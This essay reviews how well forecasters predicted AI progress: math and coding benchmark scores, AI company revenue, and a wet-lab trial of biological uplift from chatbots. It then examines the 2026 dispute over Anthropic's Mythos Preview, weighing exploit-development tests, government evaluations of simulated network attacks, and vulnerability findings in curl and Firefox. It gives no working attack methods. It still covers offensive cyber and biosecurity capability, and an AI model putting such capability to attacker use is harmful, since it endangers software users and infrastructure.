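The forecasters' accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The median forecast from people who answered before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 was about 30% below the eventual score, while people who answered after the announcement were about 10% too high. The OSWorld result is also hard to interpret, because the test's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

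Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. About 77% of these ranges did, which is good calibration on average, but the figure was 87% for SWE-bench and only 58% for revenue. Just over a third of respondents supplied ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, almost the same as the 0.25 that answering 50% to every question would have scored. On the weapons question, many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave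 meaningful help to someone with basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon that would happen.

The revenue forecast was too low because of two errors of similar size. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting figure, but OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the old figure, while actual revenue grew to about 4.8 times the newer one. Either error alone would have made the forecast too low by a little over a quarter, and together they made it too low by nearly half.

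### The monthly expert panel

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has run surveys roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The organisers pay experts up to $2,000 a year, with prizes for accuracy. They usually ask for a middle forecast, a low one that the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. Arvind Narayanan, the moderate sceptic, is a co-author of the paper.

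| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | Experts: 55% by end of 2027, 75% by end of 2030 | 40.7% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | November–December 2025 | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% just after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon at end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |
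| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue at end of 2026 | Not stated | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize problem | August–September 2025 | Experts: 10% by end of 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |

The revenue row and the September 2026 FrontierMath score come from Todd, who sits on the panel. No result has fallen short of its forecast so far.

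FrontierMath's problems resemble ones a doctoral student might work on for days. Eight teams of strong mathematics undergraduates and specialists averaged 19% on a sample of them in a four-and-a-half-hour competition at MIT. The best AI score was also 19% when the panel first answered. The experts were closer to the truth than the public, whose median forecast for 2030 was 50%, but AI passed the experts' 2030 figure more than four years early. Forecasts like these go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cited the panel's 55% and 75% as evidence that experts expected major progress, but seven months later both numbers were far too low.

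AI also came to solve harder problems. Some panellists had pointed out that models solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's top tier. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician judges that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time without help. FrontierMath also has a collection of 49 problems that were unsolved when its organisers chose them. By autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five of them, and people working with AI had solved another five.

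The programming result needs more caution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, the score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. A reader pointed out below the article that the set contained only 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% for 2026 was about two problems, and each extra solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The experts' forecasts were too low on either figure, but the gap looks larger as a percentage than as a count of problems.

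Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the Millennium Prize question, but their written reasons are more informative than the medians. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, reports that people with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 Hassabis had said his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and the result would come within "a year or year and a half". People with low forecasts mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about these problems.

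OpenAI, not DeepMind, announced a Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026, about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. The work reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). One panellist had doubted that companies had much economic incentive to build systems that could solve such problems. The panellist reasoned sensibly about revenue but overlooked how much a company would pay for the prestige.

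The forecast may have been low partly because of the prize rules. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many panellists thought this made a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do. Others took the question to be about the mathematics, so a single percentage combined answers to two different questions, as it did in the Olympiad markets. If the September result counts, the median expert's 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of −2.3.

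No group on the panel stood out as having foreseen all this. Murphy and colleagues compared forecasts on questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of these questions. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed in only 7.8% of comparisons, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Industry staff were not noticeably more bullish than economists, though these subgroups are small enough that modest differences could go undetected.

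A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed that the survey had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress when 2030 came. The average expert's answer was 23%. Widely repeated summaries reported this as the average expert's probability of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing cures for cancer on its own. That probability could be very different. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid", would answer 23%.

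### The researchers who said 2054

People who build AI systems made the largest error. In December 2024 the Expert Survey on Progress in AI questioned more than 1,000 researchers who had published at the field's leading conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved such a problem 21 months after the survey.

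Probably few researchers wrote down that date themselves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains how analysts handled earlier rounds of the same survey. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then combined the curves, and both steps involved judgement. A median of 2054 is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

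So the researchers gave 2026 some probability, and a scoring rule would use that probability. Suppose the yearly chance of a solution was constant and the cumulative chance reached 50% after 30 years. The chance of a solution within 21 months would then be about 4%, for a log score of −3.2. The true figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve, but any plausible curve with a median that late gives the first two years very little probability.

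The expert panel made its forecasts about nine months later. Assuming the probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2040, they reach 50% in the late 2030s, about 15 years earlier than the researchers' median. The panel had seen AI win Olympiad gold that July, but its question also covered AI that substantially helped a human mathematician. Because the two surveys also asked different people, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the Olympiad result.

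### When forecasters expected too much

In 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to see whether chatbots helped novices with laboratory work. It gave 153 people eight weeks, the necessary materials and very little instruction. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. These tasks resemble steps in rebuilding a dangerous virus, so biosecurity specialists cared about the outcome. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use leading language models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

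Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report these predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
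| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. AI made no significant difference, and the group with AI did slightly worse. Superforecasters were the most accurate, and virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate. Even without AI, virologists expected more than four times the actual success rate, possibly because they had forgotten how hard these techniques are for a beginner. The samples were small, though, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

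The trial was also small, and its percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the true success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 13%. The median forecast of 27% is above that range, and the superforecasters' 16% is just above it. AI may still have helped somewhat, so the trial is better evidence that the forecasters expected too much than that the models were useless.

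This result contrasts with OpenAI's decision to raise its weapons rating, which forecasters had thought unlikely. Both concerned biological help to people with little training, but forecasters were wrong in opposite directions. One reason may be that the trial used models from mid-2025, while Epoch AI credits a later model, GPT-5.2, with meeting the higher rating. Another may be that a company sets its ratings largely by testing what a model knows, whereas the trial measured what hands-on work beginners could do.

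Forecasters also overestimated other things outside a computer, including the supply of cheap hydrogen, the amount of carbon capture and public worry about AI. They underestimated results on most tests that a computer can mark. Revenue is an exception to this pattern, because it depends on what millions of customers do, yet forecasters still greatly underestimated it.

### Expecting the old trend to return

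Both mistakes that Todd found in his own forecasts also appear across the panel's forecasts. One was to predict a pace between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a baseline time horizon of an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which would require the horizon to double about every seven months. That is almost exactly the long-run rate since 2019, but much slower than the rate since 2024. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so nearly all the growth that experts had expected in eight months had appeared in under three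 weeks.

These rates come from METR's 50% series, and the 80% horizon may not grow at the same speed. A single strong model can also score above the trend until the trend catches up. But the question was about the longest horizon achieved by the end of the year, so the figure could only rise from there.

The error from splitting the difference between two trends grows with time, even though the compromise looks cautious. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of eight. A forecaster who expects a number of doublings halfway between the two predicts a factor of about 5.1. If the faster trend continues, her forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and 2.4 after two.

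Nobody could have known in early 2025 that the faster trend would last, and people who trusted the latest jump sometimes did worse than those who discounted it. After o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%, Epoch AI's review predicted that the score would end 2025 clearly above 50% and considered even 75% a reasonable forecast. The score reached 40.7%. OpenAI had measured o3's result itself, and Epoch AI's own tests put it closer to 19%, so the real jump was smaller than reported. A forecaster who discounted the jump would have been more accurate about 2025 but badly wrong about 2026.

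### Drawing straight lines through test scores

Todd's other mistake was to project test scores by adding points, when low scores tend to multiply. Scores can't keep doubling as they near 100%, so forecasters need a rule that works over the whole range. A common rule uses odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. A score of 20% means odds of one to four. If the odds grow by the same factor every month, the score grows by nearly that factor while it is low, rises fastest around 50%, and levels off near 100%.

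FrontierMath shows how much it matters whether a trend is measured in percentage points or in odds. Murphy and colleagues put the best score at 1.03% in June 2024, and it was 19% when the panel first answered in the summer of 2025. Over those 13 months or so, the score rose 18 percentage points and the odds of a correct answer grew about 22-fold. The table extends both trends from mid-July 2025.

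| Date | Straight line | Steady growth in the odds | Panel's expert median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27% | 47% | – | 40.7% |
| September 2026 | 38% | 87% | – | 94% |
| End of 2027 | 60% | over 99% | 55% | – |
| End of 2030 | over 100% | over 99% | 75% | – |

The odds rule came much closer to both results. It predicted somewhat too much progress for 2025 and too little for 2026. The experts' median forecast was a little below the straight line for 2027 and far below it for 2030. Most of them must have expected progress to stop multiplying and even to add fewer points per year than before.

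Their written reasons support this. One panellist with a high forecast argued that gains would speed up as scores approached 50%, because test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Many with low forecasts assumed the same curve but thought the steep part was over. At 19%, that could be true only if the models' ceiling was far below 100%. This looked plausible for a few months, because the best score rose to 29% in August 2025 and was still there when the organisers published their paper in November.

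The odds rule looks better in hindsight than it could have looked at the time. A score of 1% on a test of several hundred problems depends on a few correct answers. If the June 2024 score had been 2%, the same calculation would have given 77% for September 2026 instead of 87%. Much of the rise also came in a single jump, when reasoning models arrived, and one score from before a jump and one from after it are a poor guide to a steady rate.

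Forecasting with an S-curve also requires a guess about the ceiling. Many respondents in the AI Digest survey applied the curve correctly to SWE-bench Verified. Scores had begun to climb steeply, so these respondents forecast 88%, near the point where they expected the test to saturate. The best model reached only 81%, although the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. Epoch AI's reviewer was slightly puzzled, and suspected that models still fell short on some problems or that the shortfall was chance.

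## Why sceptics underestimated AI hacking ability, and where they were right

Even the bullish respondents to the AI Digest's survey badly underestimated how well AI would hack in 2025. They forecast the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional security competitions in which contestants look for weaknesses in computer programs. The best score at the time of the survey was 35%. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 62%, and the result was 82%.

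The miss was larger than a 20-point gap suggests. A 35% chance of solving a task means odds of about 0.54 to one. The forecast implied that these odds would triple, but they rose more than eightfold. On a logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling of the odds equally, the gain was about twice what the forecasters expected (2.1 against 1.1). They also expected the odds to roughly triple on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test, but those odds rose only 1.7-fold. They seem to have applied one general estimate of AI progress to both tests, without evidence that hacking would improve faster.

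A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely causes of the error. Some respondents noted the test's difficulty but didn't extrapolate the recent trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second group may have understood the technology perfectly well, since a low forecast was sensible if they thought companies would publish only modest results.

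A year later, the best-known sceptics assumed the reverse, that an AI company would exaggerate its model's hacking ability to get attention.

### The objections to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair their own software. The company claimed a leap in two skills that an attacker needs, *vulnerability discovery* (finding a weakness in software) and *exploit development* (turning a known weakness into a working attack). Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". In the New York Times, the columnist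 Thomas Friedman warned that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system.

The next day Marcus replied in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that there was no need to panic yet. He wrote that Anthropic had made the test much easier than real life by turning off "sandboxing", which confines a program so that a fault in it can't spread. He added that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. Marcus granted that Mythos was more sophisticated than the open models, and he thought the demonstration proved that governments and engineers needed to prepare better. But he objected that Anthropic and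 the media had led people to see an immediate threat.

The computer scientist Cal Newport argued the following week, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, that the ability wasn't new. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given, while its predecessor exploited almost none. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, had found more than 500 flaws that nobody knew about. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known hacking test, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and Newport called this solid incremental progress.

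Both men were right to distinguish a model's hacking ability from the catastrophe Friedman feared. Some of their arguments about that ability were much weaker than others.

### The missing safeguards

Marcus was correct about the sandbox. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, describes a test based on the Firefox web browser without its sandbox or other outer defences. Each model started from crashes that testers had already found and made 250 attempts to turn them into exploits. Full success meant getting the browser to run any code the model supplied.

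| Firefox test | Opus 4.6, any success | Opus 4.6, full success | Mythos Preview, any success | Mythos Preview, full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 15.2% | 0.8% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Without the two most useful bugs | 7.6% | – | 85.2% | 4.4% |

The missing safeguards gave Opus 4.6 the same advantage, but it fully succeeded in only about 2 of 250 attempts, compared with about 181 for Mythos. They therefore can't explain the difference between the models. They do mean that Mythos's 72.4% success rate is not its chance of breaking into a browser in ordinary use.

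The second row is more awkward for Anthropic than anything Marcus raised. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs, and without them Mythos rarely achieved full success. It still achieved at least partial success in 85.2% of attempts, about eleven times as often as Opus 4.6. The older model was far behind on both versions of the test, but the headline figure measured how reliably Mythos could exploit two unusually helpful bugs, which is a narrower skill than most readers would have assumed.

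Outside testing soon supported both Anthropic and Marcus. The British government's AI Security Institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level competition tasks. No model could solve any task at that level before April 2025. The institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

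However, these simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but that nobody yet knew whether it could attack well-defended ones. That is close to what Marcus said about the threat.

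### A test with little room left

Newport's two percentages come from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities. The model gets a description of each one and has to make the flawed program crash. The success rate rose from 66.6% for the older model to 83.1% for Mythos, so Mythos failed about half as often (16.9% of the time, down from 33.4%). The improvement sounds more modest when described as 16.5 percentage points.

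That comparison was too generous to Mythos. About a week after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score to 73.8% in a footnote to *Claude Opus 4.7*, the launch page for another model. It had changed the settings of the software through which Opus 4.6 works, to bring out more of the model's hacking ability. A correction in the other direction is also needed, because about 5% of the tasks are described too vaguely for any model to solve, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence.

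| How to compare the two models | Opus 4.6 failures | Mythos Preview failures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores Newport used | 33.4% | 16.9% | 49% |
| Corrected score for Opus 4.6 | 26.2% | 16.9% | 35% |
| Corrected score, solvable tasks only | 22.3% | 12.5% | 44% |

Newport's choice of test matters more than his arithmetic. CyberGym was close to saturated, with the best models near the highest score anyone could get. Epoch AI suspects that the true ceiling is below 95%, because the instructions don't make clear that a model must use the particular flaw described. If a crash from any flaw counted, leading models would score above 95%, so many of the remaining failures may be cases where the model crashed the program in a way the test didn't accept. Even a perfect score would have been only about 21 points above the corrected Opus 4.6 score, so CyberGym could not have shown a huge leap.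 Results on Cybench had surprised forecasters only months earlier, but by April it had the same problem.

Epoch AI tried to get round this by combining about fifteen hacking tests into one index, including newer tests on which scores can still rise a lot. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A forecaster who had extended the trend perfectly would have expected a model this capable around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

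Much of the jump comes from four tests: one built by Anthropic, one built by the AI Security Institute, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which use real weaknesses in widely used software. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos's ability in this area a "step-change over previous frontier models". They work for Anthropic, but Epoch AI's index also suggests a jump in ability.

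The index mostly measures exploit development, and its interval for Mythos is wide, running from three months ahead of trend, which would be ordinary for a good model, to 13 months, which would be extraordinary. The intervals for Mythos and GPT-5.5 also overlap, so the index alone doesn't prove a large gap between them. Even the low end puts Mythos above the trend, but the trend itself was steep, so Marcus can reasonably say that a model seven months ahead of it isn't off the chart. Newport went further and suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few tests. The newer tests make that very hard to believe.

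Many people also compared GPT-5.5 with the wrong version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had let some outsiders test an early version, which was weaker than the one it gave to Glasswing's participants in April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* accurately reported results for the early version. Some sceptics concluded that Anthropic must have exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 was just as good and its release had brought no disaster. The institute then tested a newer version.

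| Model | "The Last Ones" (company network) | "Cooling Tower" (industrial control system) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts, a gap that wide in Mythos's favour would appear by chance almost one time in five if the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the first simulation. The second simulation is better evidence because no model had completed it before. The agreement with Epoch AI's index is also better evidence.

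Professional evaluators of AI hacking ability were also too slow to see it accelerate. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon for hacking tasks, at 80% reliability, was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

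Nobody knows by how much, because the institute's tests had also become too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The institute kept the limit low to compare new models with old ones. Without it, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a horizon.

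### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Newport used Mythos's CyberGym score to show how much better it was at finding vulnerabilities. But CyberGym gives the model a description of the vulnerability, so the score is very little evidence of how well it can find one. Treating discovery and exploitation as one skill confused the argument on both sides, because the evidence of a jump is strong for exploitation and much weaker for discovery.

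The sceptics' claim that open models could do much the same comes from an experiment by AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company's Stanislav Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the code containing each one, and gave it to small, cheap models with some context. All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw that had survived for 27 years in another operating system. One model explained it completely, while another declared the code secure.

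Recognising a flaw in a short extract of code is far easier than finding it among hundreds of thousands of files, most of which yield nothing. Fort acknowledged that his experiment did not test this kind of search. After he published, a reader tried one of the models on the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code every time, but they also wrongly flagged the corrected code in 12 of 18 runs. Only one model got all its runs right.

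At those rates, an alarm is only one and a half times as likely when the flaw is present as when it is absent. Suppose one piece of code in a thousand contains a flaw like this, and the models raise false alarms on the rest as often as they did on the corrected code. An alarm would raise the chance of a flaw from 0.1% to 0.15%, and a human would have to check hundreds of alarms to find one real problem. Corrected code is unusually hard to judge because it looks almost identical to the flawed version, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code may be lower. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that a small model could have replaced Mythos.

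Fort drew a different lesson, that the model matters less than the system around it, which chooses where to look, checks the results and discards false alarms. His company offers such a system, but it also has a record to support the claim. Since mid-2025 its system had found more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders validated, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It used models from several makers, and Anthropic's were not consistently the best. In an online exchange about the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort complained that critics confused his "toy experiments" with these discoveries. The complaint is fair, because the discoveries are much better evidence than the experiment that made headlines. Fort also conceded that Mythos stood out in devising complex exploits. None of the small models had found the most inventive step in Anthropic's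 FreeBSD attack, though some proposed alternatives that nobody has tested.

Marcus's point about open models has become truer with time. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that by late June a range of other AI security tools rivalled Mythos at finding and exploiting serious flaws. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher used Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, to discover new vulnerabilities in real software. This is a poor reason to relax, because criminals can download an open model, whereas Anthropic could withhold Mythos from them. If cheap open models had already been as capable as Mythos in April, the threat would have been greater, even though Anthropic's model would have been less remarkable.

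### What happened at curl

The sceptics' strongest evidence about AI's ability to find vulnerabilities comes from curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that someone with access to the AI model Mythos scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code for him. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were documented behaviour, and the last was an ordinary bug.

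Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier AI tools, which had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had been able to find the easy bugs first, and that Mythos might do better on other programs. He also thought that AI tools in general were far better at finding bugs than any traditional code scanner, a point that readers who quoted him against Mythos tended to leave out.

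In June, Epoch AI inferred from Stenberg's account that earlier AI tools seemed to have already found all the flaws in curl that Mythos could have found. That looked reasonable at the time, but many more flaws were found in curl over the rest of the year.

| When in 2026 | Who searched | Vulnerabilities in curl |
|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview, one scan | 5 claimed, 1 confirmed, low severity |
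| June | Everyone, for one release | 18 published, a record; 6 found by AISLE |
| September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 of high severity |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claimed, 5 confirmed, all low severity |
| Whole year, to November | Everyone | 81 confirmed |

AISLE credits Stenberg's post with prompting the wave of research that led to the June record. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in the spring that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and that their quality was higher than ever. The May scan had therefore missed many flaws, as had the tools before it. The scan is poor evidence that few flaws remained, though it is decent evidence that Mythos had no extraordinary ability to find flaws in a single pass.

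The later results are mixed. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn, Stenberg credits AISLE with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual has found. But Anthropic's scanner, a free service for important open-source software, found the September flaw, one of the worst in a long time. In May, Stenberg had written that the last high-severity flaw dated from October 2023. Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the scanner uses, so Mythos may not have found the September flaw.

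Epoch AI had suggested that Mythos's advantage in discovery was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged the severity of flaws better. If the scanner uses a similar model, the November batch supports the claim about false alarms, since 41 of the 45 reports described real defects. But the scanner reported all 45 as vulnerabilities, and curl's developers classed 36 of them as ordinary bugs, a much larger share than in other people's reports that year. The developers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the difference. Even so, a scanner that judged severity well would have sent far fewer reports.

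The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mythos then found 271 in a later version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. That is about twelve times as many, in code the older model had already searched. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers, although Mythos found no new kinds of flaw.

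But the number of flaws found depends on the effort put into searching as well as on the model used. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, so organisations could afford to search far more thoroughly than before. Separating skill from effort would require testing Opus 4.6 and Mythos on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI found no such comparison, nor any unsaturated test of discovery alone. It therefore left open how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, but considered the jump in exploit development clear.

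### The seller's interest

Newport advised discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until outsiders have checked them. This is sensible, but discounting a claim doesn't mean believing the opposite. Suppose a reader thought before April that Anthropic's next model had a 40% chance of being much better at hacking than the last one. If the company would have announced a leap whether or not there was one, she learns nothing from the announcement and should stay at 40%. She has a reason to go lower only if Anthropic is more likely to announce a leap when there hasn't been one.

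Sceptics who dismissed the claim as marketing often gave it a lower probability than the trend suggested, without saying why. Cybench scores had more than doubled in 2025, so even someone who ignored the announcement should have started with a fairly high probability. The respondents who expected companies to hide high scores made a similar mistake by letting a plausible story about what a company would want to publish outweigh the trend. A commercial motive can explain equally well why a company would hide results or promote them, so it is weak evidence of what a model can do.

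Other parties besides Anthropic had something to gain. AISLE competes with it, and Hugging Face, whose chief executive publicised AISLE's result, runs the main website for sharing open models. Epoch AI points out that several organisations that praised Mythos had received free credits from Anthropic. Newport was stricter with Anthropic than he was with its critics. He counted one experiment twice by presenting the Hugging Face chief executive's statement and Fort's experiment as separate findings, until a reader pointed out below the article that the executive had been quoting Fort.

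Stenberg is the most useful witness because he had no AI product to sell. He had also spent years complaining about worthless AI-written reports, and he publicly changed his mind when they improved.

### Thirty years of false alarms

Experienced people also doubted the warnings about Mythos because they had heard so many like them. American officials and commentators began warning of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" in the early 1990s. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) notes that none of the predicted systemic collapses had happened. Even in the war in Ukraine, where Russian hackers attacked the electricity grid and communications, conventional weapons did most of the damage. AI companies have a shorter history of such warnings. Newport quoted a commentator who compared Anthropic's launches to Apple's, except that "the product is existential dread", and one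 of Marcus's readers remembered rumours in 2024 that an OpenAI model was too dangerous to release.

This history is a good reason to doubt Friedman's prediction about what criminals and terrorists would be able to do to a country's infrastructure. It has much less bearing on Anthropic's claim that a model could find flaws and exploit them. The old warnings were about damage, and they failed for reasons that had little to do with whether anyone could write an exploit. Attackers often preferred spying or theft to destruction, and defenders repaired what broke. A forecaster could consistently have given a 95% chance that no catastrophe would follow Mythos and a 95% chance that it was much better at hacking than Opus 4.6. Judging whether serious harm did follow requires evidence from after April.

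The earlier alarms also came when the supply of skilled attackers grew slowly, because people take years to learn the work. Forecasters can rely on that record of alarms as long as the same conditions last, but the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete has been doubling within months.

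## Whether the predicted harm from AI hacking followed

The warnings about Mythos Preview were that the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors and that serious damage would follow once attackers had a model like it. The first claim held up well for exploit development. The evidence on the second comes from what criminals and governments did between April and December 2026.

### The forecasts of spring 2026

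On 7 April Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers *zero-days*, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in essentially all software. "It would be chaos," he added. On 10 April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert collected all three statements in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

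Mowshowitz and Wiblin described what would happen if attackers obtained the model, and Anthropic was trying to prevent that. None of the three statements has a date, a probability or a measure of damage, so they can't be scored the way a tournament forecast can.

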